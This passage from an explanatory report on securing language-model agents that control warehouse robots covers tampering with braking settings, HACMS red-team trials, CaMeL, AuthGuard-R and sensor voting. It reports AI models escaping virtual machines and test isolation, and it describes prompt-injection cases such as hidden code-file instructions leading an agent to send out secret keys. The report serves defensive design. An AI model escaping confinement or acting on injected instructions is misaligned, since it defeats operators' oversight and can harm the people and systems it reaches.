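√(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.5) = √2 ≈ 1.4 m/s.

The robot has lost less than a third of its speed. More generally, if the true braking strength is a and the setting is a higher value s, the speed on impact is v√(1 − a/s). The reaction time cancels out because the controller allows for it correctly. With a setting of 8 m/s², the robot would hit at 1.7 m/s. A wrong reaction time is also dangerous. If the breach sets it to zero without changing the braking strength, the controller waits until 1.0 m to command braking, and the robot hits at about 1.3 m/s.

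In all these cases the controller's code is unchanged. A check against the manufacturer's original program would pass, and a mathematical proof of the program would still be correct, because the program does what it should with the number it has. The settings therefore belong inside the boundary, with the same protection as the code.

The designers can add a limit to the program itself, so that it rejects any braking strength above the value that engineers measured on the real robot. The controller can also compare the setting with the robot's actual deceleration whenever it makes a full-strength stop. A mismatch, such as a setting of 4 m/s² when the robot slows at only 2 m/s², would reveal a problem whether it came from an attack, an honest mistake or a worn brake. A wet floor that halves the braking strength has the same effect as the attacker's change, and the robot would again hit at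 1.4 m/s.

### Separate hardware and shared hardware

Early Simplex designs ran all three components as ordinary software on one computer, so their safety also depended on the operating system. Mohan and colleagues designed a version to keep a machine safe even if an attacker had full administrator rights on its main computer. They put the safety controller and decision module on a separate programmable chip, which also held the connections to the sensors and motor. The main computer could propose motor commands but couldn't send them directly to the motor.

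The researchers tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart has to keep upright. To simulate an attack, they took over the main controller and sent the motor the highest voltage in the direction that would topple the rod fastest. The decision module, which monitored only the pendulum, detected the attack after five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds.

A second, much faster detection method timed each cycle of the control program. A cycle normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the separate chip raised an alarm if one took less than 4.6 or more than 5.7 microseconds. It could detect extra code within 5.7 microseconds, before the code had much effect on the pendulum. The researchers imitated malicious code by adding loops of arithmetic, so they didn't show how well the timing check resists an attacker who tries to match the expected timing. They argued that the physical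 check would still protect the machine from such an attacker.

The timing check wouldn't work on the warehouse agent because it needs a program that takes nearly the same time in every cycle, and a language model's response time varies with what it reads and writes. Nesti and colleagues note that even the hardware that speeds up neural networks introduces highly variable delays. The physical check can still be used. At 2 m/s the robot travels 20 cm in 0.1 s, and a 0.1 s delay fits within the 0.2 s reaction time.

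Mohan and colleagues also assume that only authorised engineers can reach the separate chip, that nobody updates the system remotely and that most updates tune parameters without affecting safety. These assumptions were reasonable for a power plant in 2012 but are doubtful for a fleet of robots that receives updates over a network. The braking calculation also shows that tuning one parameter of the safety controller can by itself cause a collision.

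A second computer also adds cost, weight and power consumption. Nesti and colleagues instead put both sides on one chip and separated them with a hypervisor, a small layer of software that divides a machine into virtual computers. One virtual computer runs the neural network under Linux, and the other handles the sensors, motors, safety controller and monitor. The hypervisor also has to divide up the shared cache and memory bandwidth so that a busy or hostile program on the Linux side can't slow down the safety side.

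The experiments confirmed that the fallback protects the machines from faults in the neural network. The study did not focus on the hypervisor's security features, so the results are weaker evidence of protection against attackers. In this design, the hypervisor and the chip are both part of the trusted computing base. For the warehouse robot, whose braking calculation is simple enough for a cheap processor, a separate controller seems worth the extra hardware.

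### The HACMS trials

The best evidence that separation can withstand skilled attackers comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. CSIRO's *Starting 2017 off strong* lists the four vehicles it covered: a small quadcopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter and two ground vehicles. The researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's system from scratch and retrofitted the other three. When the project started, a red team of professional attackers could take over the systems remotely (DARPA, 2025).

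The defence relied on seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what each program can access. A microkernel contains only the functions that need this power, and seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of code. Its developers proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. Engineers can use seL4 to divide a computer into partitions that communicate only through channels the engineers have set up.

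The red team had the design documents, source code and compiled programs. The researchers also gave it an untrusted Linux system on the quadcopter to attack from, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4. This starting point is close to the warehouse case, where designers should assume that the attacker already controls the agent's computer.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 mission near Mesa, Arizona, that the helicopter flew without its safety pilot touching the controls. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the main mission computer. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect safe flight. The attackers couldn't get from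 those subsystems to the ones that kept the helicopter in the air.

DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker convention DEF CON in 2021 and invited people to attack it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that they failed. In a demonstration, attackers had entered a conventional version through its video camera, replaced the encryption keys that protected its communications and flown it to their own base.

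Failed attacks alone are limited evidence of security. Anderson warned in 1972 that when a team of testers fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown, because the result depends so much on who was on the team. The HACMS results are stronger than the tests of language-model safeguards described earlier because, in addition to the red team's finite number of attacks, they include a proof that covers every input a partition can send to the kernel, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

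The proof assumes, however, that the processor works as its manual says and that the start-up code is correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be trustworthy or restricted, and the engineers must have set up the right partitions and channels. The proof also doesn't rule out timing leaks, where the time one partition takes reveals information to another. Anderson similarly lists what a reference monitor depends on but doesn't provide: reliable identification of users, physical protection, secure communications and working hardware.

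Secure communications matter especially for a vehicle that takes orders by radio. Fisher reports in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the HACMS researchers proved for the whole system that the vehicle rejects malformed messages and messages without valid authentication, and that it acts on authenticated ones. So an attacker who steals the right key can send orders that the vehicle will obey, and the proof will still hold. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens both the HACMS approach and run-time monitoring used by itself, and explores ways to combine the two.

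The most useful result for AI agents may be that the researchers didn't have to rebuild everything. Fisher reports that they rewrote only the security-critical code and isolated the rest in "legacy" partitions. A designer can likewise put a language model in its own partition and verify what surrounds it, even though nobody can verify the model itself the way the developers verified seL4.

### Whether a capable agent can break any confinement

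The HACMS red team was made up of people with limited time and patience, but some security researchers expect that a sufficiently capable agent will eventually find a flaw in whatever confines it. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses a test report in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to keep programs away from the real one. According to the report, the escape was possible because ordinary virtual machines have a large attack surface, and even display support adds code that an agent can exploit.

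OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and the AI hosting company Hugging Face. This was a failure of complete mediation because the controls did not cover every route to the outside.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that such failures show that the designers hadn't applied the principle to the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect routes, not that containment is impossible. The paper accepts that covering the whole boundary is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

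After an escape, someone can always trace the route and say that mediation was incomplete there, so the principle of complete mediation is useful only if engineers can judge beforehand whether they have covered every route. Their ability to do so depends on the size of the system they are checking. A coding agent may need to install software, search the web and use services that other agents also use, and nobody can list every way these might interact. The robot's controller has one narrow input from the agent, and engineers can trace every wire and every way to change its memory.

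In a passage that a reader quotes under Schneier's post, the tester also describes running the agent against Firecracker, a virtual machine system designed to have a minimal attack surface. The agent froze the machine but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time. Freezing the machine would be serious if it also ran the brake. This is another reason to give the controller its own processor and a brake that closes when the controller stops responding.

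Greater capability helps an agent only if there is a flaw to find or a person to persuade. An agent that finds a flaw in Linux gains control of its own computer, but it can't rewrite a memory chip that isn't connected to that computer. It might have more success persuading a technician to connect the chip.

Operators can also weaken separation without any attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. The company says that better safeguards have made a failure less likely, while wider access has increased the damage a failure could do. A warehouse operator may want to connect the braking controller to the fleet's dashboard so staff can adjust every robot from one screen. If the agent can also reach the dashboard,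 the connection gives it a path to the braking setting again.

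## Authorising an agent's actions outside the model

An attacker who can't reach the braking controller can still forge a message that makes the agent deliver solvent to the battery chargers. Confining the agent doesn't prevent this, because its job is to deliver goods. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a similar risk in an office, where an injected instruction can send confidential data in a plausible message if the sandbox permits email. To prevent such harm, designers need a check that someone entitled to request the action did so.

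### Safe actions and authorised actions

An action is safe if it creates no unacceptable risk in the current state. It is authorised if it falls within what an entitled person has asked for. A robot that drives carefully to the wrong loading bay is acting safely but without authorisation. If an entitled person orders it to drive at full speed down an aisle full of staff, the action is authorised but unsafe, and the brake should override the order.

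*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) studies plans that pass a robot's safety checks but depart from the mission its operator approved. These plans are a form of harm within limits. The table applies some of the paper's categories to the warehouse.

| What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Destination | The robot takes a pallet meant for bay 2 to bay 7, where a thief's van is waiting |
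| Object | It collects a crate of phones instead of a crate of manuals |
| Area | It takes a route through a room that the task doesn't require |
| Capability | It records video of the staff on a job that needs only navigation |
| Quantity | It removes forty boxes when the order was for twelve |

An attacker might also present a valid order to a different, stronger robot, or hold a robot up with false warnings.

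The designers could prevent some of this with more safety rules, such as one that keeps solvent away from the chargers. But they would have to foresee every harmful delivery, and no safety rule can distinguish the customer's van from the thief's. An authorisation check instead allows only the actions that the current task needs.

### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing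 records.

The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to show which one it was using. The proposed remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A user who wants output in a file must then give the compiler a capability for that file, which the user can do only if they already have one.

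An agent under prompt injection uses its operator's authority to follow instructions in a stranger's text. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers should regard a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because language models, unlike databases, have no separate channels for instructions and data.

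David C therefore recommends limiting the system's actions through safeguards that don't use a language model. One simple rule is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. While the robot's agent processes a wall sign, which any passer-by could have written, it could do only what a passer-by may ask for, such as a detour. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

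The rule is hard to apply when a task combines sources. For example, an agent that has to read a carrier's email and then move a pallet needs both the information in the email and the supervisor's authority for the same action.

### Enforcing policy where actions leave the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generalises this advice. It treats the model as untrusted and puts the security check at the action boundary, meaning every interface through which the agent reads or changes something protected. For the warehouse agent, these interfaces include the navigation software, the stock database and the mail server. An authorised person sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can make it more permissive. The check works the same way whether an attack, a model error or a misaligned goal caused the request.

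The paper sets out five principles. Three are familiar from the braking controller: tamper resistance, complete mediation and allowance for human error. The other two are:

- **Least privilege.** A component gets only the permissions its task requires.
- **Secure information flow.** Sensitive information must not reach places where the policy forbids it, even through a series of permitted steps.

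The paper applies these principles to eleven real attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the programming agent Devin. Its table links all eleven to a failure of secure information flow, six to excessive privilege, three to incomplete mediation, two to tampering with trusted components and two to human error. In one case, hidden instructions in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out through a network command that the designers had exempted from human approval. Reading the file and running the command were each legitimate, and the damage came from the flow of information between them.

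These counts show that a complete, tamper-proof check isn't enough if its policy is applied to each action separately. They don't measure how common each failure is in practice, because Rehberger published ten of the eleven attacks and most of them leak data.

An explicit policy also has the advantage that designers can narrow the set of permitted actions without allowing anything the old policy excluded, as long as the enforcement works correctly. Retraining a model to refuse one more kind of request offers no such guarantee, because the model may start to accept requests it used to refuse.

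### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies several of these principles. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the name stands for "capabilities for machine learning". CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged language model plans the work and never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined one reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan and tracks where each value came from.

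Suppose a supervisor tells the warehouse agent to take pallet 12 to the bay named in the carrier's latest email. CaMeL would handle the task as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the supervisor's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts a bay number and sends pallet 12 to that bay.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as coming from outside the company.
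3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model and asks for a bay number. It accepts an answer only in that form. The answer, "7", inherits the email's tag.
4. Before it starts the delivery, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that looks at the tool, the values and their tags. If the policy accepts destinations only from the supervisor or the loading schedule, the interpreter refuses bay 7 or asks the supervisor to confirm it.

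If the email also contains an instruction to open the gate, it may corrupt the quarantined model's output, but that model can't open anything, and the program has no line that opens the gate. The attacker can change only the bay number. Willison's 2023 design would have let that false number through, because it protected the choice of actions but not the values used in them. CaMeL's tags and policies protect the values too.

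*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) added a check before the program starts. The software converts the plan into a diagram of every path it could take, and a tool called a model checker searches all of these paths for one that breaks a rule. A rule might require a supervisor's approval before any solvent moves. If the checker finds a path without that approval, the privileged model gets a description of it and can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

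### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. Each model faced 949 attacked tasks in each configuration. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it.

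Most of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had almost nothing to stop on the strongest models. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect which attacks the benchmark includes, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model in large tests. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the figures measure only the effect of separating plan from data.

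Every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent's plan didn't change, but it put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also sent the data to an outsider. A fleet manager's agent could similarly turn a line from a carrier's email into an order for a robot.

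Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by giving each agent two input channels. One carries instructions and must not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries values derived from tool output, along with their tags, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the content of those values. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

CaMeL lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating the channels lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest models.

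A fixed plan can also contain choices that an attacker can influence. Suppose the plan sends the pallet to bay 7 if bay 2 is closed. A forged "closed" sign at bay 2 diverts the pallet without adding any instruction to the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. It matters most for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because their plans need branches for pop-ups, failed clicks and anything else that might appear.

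*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 101 tasks in areas including warehouse logistics. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against one with separate planning and reading models. The paper's own system, COBRA, fixes in advance which sites, tools and values each branch may use. None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, and it was 97% as useful as the two-model agent.

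The researchers designed these attacks to test COBRA's components and counted an attack as successful only if the action broke the limits on the current branch. A forged sign that sends the pallet to an approved fallback bay therefore does not count as a successful attack. COBRA limits an attacker to outcomes that the plan allows, so whoever writes the plan has to make sure each one is acceptable.

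### Labels that spread to everything

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control. The system labels each piece of data, usually with its source and who may read it, and updates the labels as programs use the data. A value computed from several inputs takes the least trusted of their labels. If the interpreter combines a trusted pallet number with a bay number from an email, the result is untrusted.

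Even in ordinary software, labels can spread further than designers want. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such agents mathematically, gives an example in which an agent emails an address it found in untrusted text. The subject and body are trusted when the policy checks them. When the program then adds the message to a queue, it combines them with the address, so all the fields carry the untrusted label.

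The problem is much worse inside a language model. A program's code shows which inputs each line uses, but nobody can yet say reliably which parts of a model's context affected an answer. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, the only cautious choice is to give the output every label in the input. If the warehouse agent has seen an order, a wall sign and a message from a visitor, each route it plans carries all three labels. A policy based on those labels must either reject all of these routes or accept them all, including any that an attacker has influenced.

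CaMeL limits the spread by keeping untrusted text away from the planner and giving the quarantined model only the text needed for one question. Researchers have also proposed estimating how much each input matters, for example by removing the wall sign and checking whether the route changes. This could make labels more useful, but it would replace a guarantee with an estimate, and attackers could search for cases where the estimate is wrong.

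Designers also need to allow exceptions, because otherwise no outside information could affect an important action. Endorsement lets a system treat an untrusted value as trusted for one purpose, as when the supervisor confirms bay 7. Declassification lets a system release specific sensitive information. A digital signature on the carrier's email can support an endorsement, but it proves only who sent the email, not that the bay number is right.

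Even a well-designed plan may reveal something about the user's data, such as whether a certain email arrived. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore defines an agent as secure if prompt injection lets the attacker learn nothing about the user's data beyond what they could learn from a reference agent.

### AuthGuard-R

Chepuri and Srivastava designed AuthGuard-R for robots. An operator's request becomes a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator confirms the mission and signs it digitally. The language model can then propose any action, but the robot carries it out only if two separate gates accept it:

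execute = authorised under the signed mission AND safe in the current state.

The authorisation gate checks the signature and then compares each part of the proposed action with the mission. It applies different rules to different fields. For example, trusted sensors may update the robot's position, but only an authenticated person may change the destination. In the paper's hospital example, a robot has a signed mission to take medicine to station 101 and sees a notice redirecting deliveries to station 103. Even if the notice is genuine, the gate rejects the new destination until the operator signs a new mission.

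The authors prove that, if the gates work as specified, every action the robot carries out is authorised and safe by the rules it was given. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the language model completely but doesn't have the operator's key and can't alter the gates.

They first wrote eleven unauthorised actions that their safety rules would allow. The safety gate alone let all eleven through. Using both gates blocked all eleven and still allowed the seven legitimate actions used as controls. Because there were only seven controls, the result is compatible with a gate that wrongly rejects up to about 35% of legitimate actions, if the controls are treated as independent.

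The main test used six kinds of injected-text attack, each meant to change a robot's mission in a different way. Two language models planned the robot's actions, and each faced ten fixed and ten adaptive attacks of each kind, for 240 trials in total. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of its 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, did so in 86. The gate rejected all 109 of these actions.

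The two models differed greatly in how often they obeyed the attacker, which supports keeping authorisation outside the model. But the gate's 109 rejections are weaker evidence than 109 independent tests would be, because the gate follows fixed rules and repeated attempts to change the same field mostly test the same line of code. The gate's errors are more likely to come from the mission it enforces. In an early run, the gate let a robot return to base when it shouldn't have. It had enforced the mission correctly, but the mission omitted the condition that the battery had to be low and had to be corrected.

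No robot moved in these experiments, and the authors haven't yet connected the system to a full simulator or to ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. The test software also assigned the source labels itself, so the trials don't show whether a real robot would label camera text or speech correctly. They also don't show whether an accepted action would produce the intended movement. If the robot's positioning system reports room 101 when the robot is in room 103, the gate may approve an action in the wrong room.

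### Turning a request into a policy

In the solvent drum case, a signed mission that names the solvent store would be enough to defeat the forged message. If the supervisor had only asked the robot to put the delivery wherever there was room, the space beside the chargers might be permitted. The protection therefore depends on how someone turns an ordinary request into a precise list of permissions.

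Choosing the right permissions is difficult even for short requests. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user of GitLab, a service for managing software projects, who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. A good policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and gives it no other access to GitLab or the browser. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The system could clear the agent's context and derive a new policy, which is secure but loses everything the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, it has to change the policy while the context contains text from strangers. The issue may also depend on another one that the user didn't mention but would probably want in the summary.

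*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a correct translation as one where the request and the formal policy agree on which actions to allow in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because requests are ambiguous. A formal rule also needs definitions for words such as "sensitive" or "trusted", and users rarely supply them. According to the paper, existing systems typically leave the translation to a language model and don't validate the result. It calls for restricted languages that make checking easier and for limits on how far a policy can differ from the request.

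Current designs catch some of the errors. In CaMeLoT, a model turns the user's request into rules drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary code rejects rules that are malformed or refer to tools the agent doesn't have. A well-formed rule with the wrong meaning would still pass. COBRA asks the user for a critical value when neither the request nor an approved source provides one. AuthGuard-R shows the operator the whole mission before signing.

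A person can notice that the destination is wrong only if they look carefully. Willison worries that people who constantly have to approve actions will start agreeing to everything. The Anthropic experiment described earlier supports this concern, since its paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through. One confirmation per mission is less tiring than one per action, but the operator then has to judge a long list of permissions at once.

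Unlike the agent's other work, the translation step can use the operator's words alone, so text on a wall can't influence it. Its mistakes are then closer to ordinary design errors than to successful attacks. But an attacker who learns that a common request produces a loose policy can still wait for someone to make that request.

### The cost in usefulness

CaMeL fails some tasks because its planner needs information it isn't allowed to see. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and then decide how to use it. CaMeL's planner has to write the program beforehand, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of what each tool returns. Developers can write these descriptions once for each set of tools.

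Planning ahead is harder when an agent works through a computer screen. Foerster and colleagues found that plans for screen-based tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that didn't run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. The protection also takes time. *ToolFence* (2026), which compares several defences, attributes CaMeL's substantial overhead to writing and interpreting the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

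Better planners should reduce these losses, as the smaller losses of the strongest models suggest. They won't help when the untrusted text specifies what to do. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a customer's email requests, no planner can write the steps without seeing the email, and an agent that follows the email lets the customer control its actions.

Authorising actions outside the model probably makes a warehouse robot lose less usefulness than an office assistant. The robot performs a few kinds of action, its bays and shelves have fixed names, and most orders already arrive as structured records. Signs can still change its route, because the route isn't a protected part of the mission. Orders such as "follow the instructions on the delivery note" are harder to handle. The operator can have someone read the note and sign a new mission, which takes a few minutes, or let the robot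 follow a note that anyone could have printed.

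## What a safety layer can know when its inputs may be false

A signed mission establishes where a pallet should go, but not what the pallet contains, where the robot is or whether someone is standing in the aisle. A safety layer gets these facts from sensors, maps, databases and sometimes text, so an attacker who can falsify them doesn't need to compromise the layer itself. Isolating the layer doesn't prevent this, because a braking controller needs outside input to detect people.

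### Deceiving an intact safety layer

| Input | False information | What the intact safety layer does |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | The aisle is clear, though a person is standing in it | Lets the robot drive on |
| Map | The fire exit is an ordinary wall | Lets the robot park in front of it |
| Tool result | The stock database lists a drum of solvent as water | Accepts a delivery beside the battery chargers |
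| Text | A printed notice says that staff no longer use aisle 4 | Accepts a faster route through aisle 4 |

In each case the code and settings are correct, and the reading alone may not show whether anyone is attacking. Feng and colleagues point out that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure in a scanner.

Some newer safety layers use a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. The layer rejects the action if the prediction ends in, say, a collision. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, describe four ways to deceive such a layer:

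- **Observations.** The attacker falsifies the starting point of the prediction, for example with a sticker that keeps the robot's vision system from registering a glass door.
- **Physics.** The attacker exploits or causes a mismatch between the learned physics and the real world, such as a floor that is more slippery than the model predicts.
- **Rules.** The layer predicts the future correctly but judges it by a rule that the attacker has changed.
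- **Confidence.** The attacker creates an unfamiliar situation in which the model is wrongly sure of itself, so the predicted risk stays below the threshold for stopping.

One recommendation is to measure how often a safety layer approves an action that turns out to be unsafe, separately from how often attackers fool the robot's main model. Even with the main model unchanged, the robot may be unsafe if its safety layer is easier to fool.

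A world model can predict a collision several seconds ahead, which a braking controller with a fixed stopping distance can't. But the world model's decision depends on the estimated state of the room, the learned physics, the rules, the threshold and the model's confidence, while the controller's depends on a distance, a speed and a few settings. Giving a safety layer more information usually lets it judge more situations but also gives an attacker more to falsify.

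### Voting among sensors

Engineers have long dealt with faulty sensors by using several sensors and comparing their readings. The robot from the braking example needs 1.4 m to stop. A person walking towards it could cover another 1.9 m in that time, so the controller should brake when the person is 3.3 m away. Three sensors measure the distance just after the person comes within that distance. An attacker then replaces one reading, and later two, with 9 m.

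| Readings (m) | Average (m) | Median (m) | Does the median trigger the brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.24, 3.26, 3.29 | 3.26 | 3.26 | Yes |
| 3.24, 3.26, **9.00** | 5.17 | 3.26 | Yes |
| 3.24, **9.00**, **9.00** | 7.08 | 9.00 | No |

An attacker who controls one reading can corrupt the average by making that reading as large as they like. The median, the middle value after sorting, withstands one false reading but not two.

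The general rule is that a median of n readings resists f false ones only if

n ≥ 2f + 1.

With n = 2f + 1, there are f readings on each side of the median. To push the median above or below every true reading, the attacker would have to control the middle reading and all f readings on one side of it, which is f + 1 in total. The attacker controls only f, so the median stays within the range of the true readings. For example, withstanding two false readings takes five sensors.

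No calculation can identify the true reading when half of the sensors may be false. If half report that a person is 3 m away and the other half report 9 m, either half could be under attack, and the readings would be the same. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves a general version for systems whose state changes over time according to known linear equations. However long such a system collects readings, no method can correct the errors if half or more of the sensors are false. The proof allows false values of any size and assumes no probability distribution for them, so it applies to a deliberate attacker. It assumes that the set of attacked sensors stays the same.

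True readings also differ a little because of noise, which an attacker can exploit. In the example, they can move the median by a few centimetres within the range of the true readings. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) discusses a similar case with three sensors, one of them under attack. Without noise, the attack is obvious because the two good sensors agree exactly. The paper's method can still pick out two sensors that are reliable enough to use when the readings are noisy.

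The controller can sometimes protect a person without having the true distance. If it acts on the shortest of the three readings, an attacker has to falsify all three to hide a person. However, the attacker can then stop the robot at any time by falsifying just one.

All these counts assume that falsifying three sensors takes three separate breaches. Fawzi and colleagues note that an attack on a sensor can equally be an attack on its communication link. If the robot's three sensors send their readings through one network switch, an attacker who takes over the switch can change all three readings at once.

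Lee, Kim and Shim (2020), in *Fully Distributed Resilient State Estimation based on Distributed Median Solver*, group sensors into banks and count the banks that an attacker compromises. To withstand attacks on q of N banks, the system must be able to determine its state from any N − 2q of them. If three sensors measure the same distance over separate wires, they form three banks, and the design withstands an attack on one because any single bank (3 − 2 = 1) is enough to determine the distance. If the three sensors share a switch or take their software from one update server, they form a single bank, and the design can't withstand an attack on it.

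Designers can have each sensor sign its readings cryptographically, so that the switch can't alter them unnoticed. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) warns that the extra computation can conflict with a control system's deadlines, especially on small processors, and that an attacker with enough resources may exceed the limit of one half. For a robot whose scanner sits a metre from its braking controller, a dedicated wire is probably simpler than cryptography.

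Signing a sensor's readings or sending them over a wire does not protect against a physical scene that misleads the sensor. A mirror or a dark sheet may fool three identical scanners in the same way, so their signed readings will agree but be wrong. Sensors that work on different principles, such as laser light and ultrasound, are harder to fool at the same time.

Voting among sensors cannot expose a false message that they all read correctly. Ten cameras would agree on the wording of a forged sign, for example. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that corrupt a camera's signal from those that place malicious text in the scene, where the camera reads it correctly. The survey covers 58 attack and 61 defence records up to August 2026 and finds that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to the integrity of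 a robot's overall picture of the world.

### When a command's safety depends on the machine's state

Accurate sensors don't help a guard that never receives their readings. Many guards for language models receive only text, which often isn't enough to judge whether a robot's action is safe. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "move forward", which may be safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff.

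Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, turned this observation into a proof and an experiment. They studied ordinary-language commands, such as "set machine speed to 100 RPM", sent to programmable logic controllers, the computers that run industrial machines. The machine in this example has a light curtain, a row of beams that detects someone reaching in. The guard should allow the command if nothing interrupts the beams and the other safety conditions hold, and deny it if something interrupts them.

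A guard that sees only the command receives identical input in both cases. If it always gives the same answer, it is right once and wrong once. If it answers at random and says "allow" with probability q, it is right with probability q when the curtain is clear and 1 − q when it isn't. The expected number of correct answers is

q + (1 − q) = 1

out of two, whatever q is. A more capable model can't improve on this, because the missing fact isn't in its input.

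The researchers wrote 15 pairs of test cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combines one command with two machine states that require opposite answers. In 12 pairs, the two states differ in only one value, such as the level in the tank. The researchers tested four small open models with the command alone, then with the machine's safety rules added, and then with the current state as well. They asked each question five times and used the most frequent answer. They counted a pair as correct only if both answers were correct.

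| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The three successes without state were luck, since the models received the same prompt twice and answered it differently. With state, Mistral 7B got about four of the 15 pairs right, the same as expected from tossing a coin. But a coin would also get both answers backwards in about four pairs, and Mistral 7B did so in none, which suggests that it used the state in a few cases. When the researchers swapped the two states in each pair, Mistral Small correctly reversed both answers in 14 pairs.

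Ordinary accuracy figures would have hidden the problem. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied all 50 cases and scored 66%, because 33 of them were unsafe. Mistral 7B allowed all 50 and scored 34%. If the test had contained more safe cases than unsafe ones, Mistral 7B would have scored higher.

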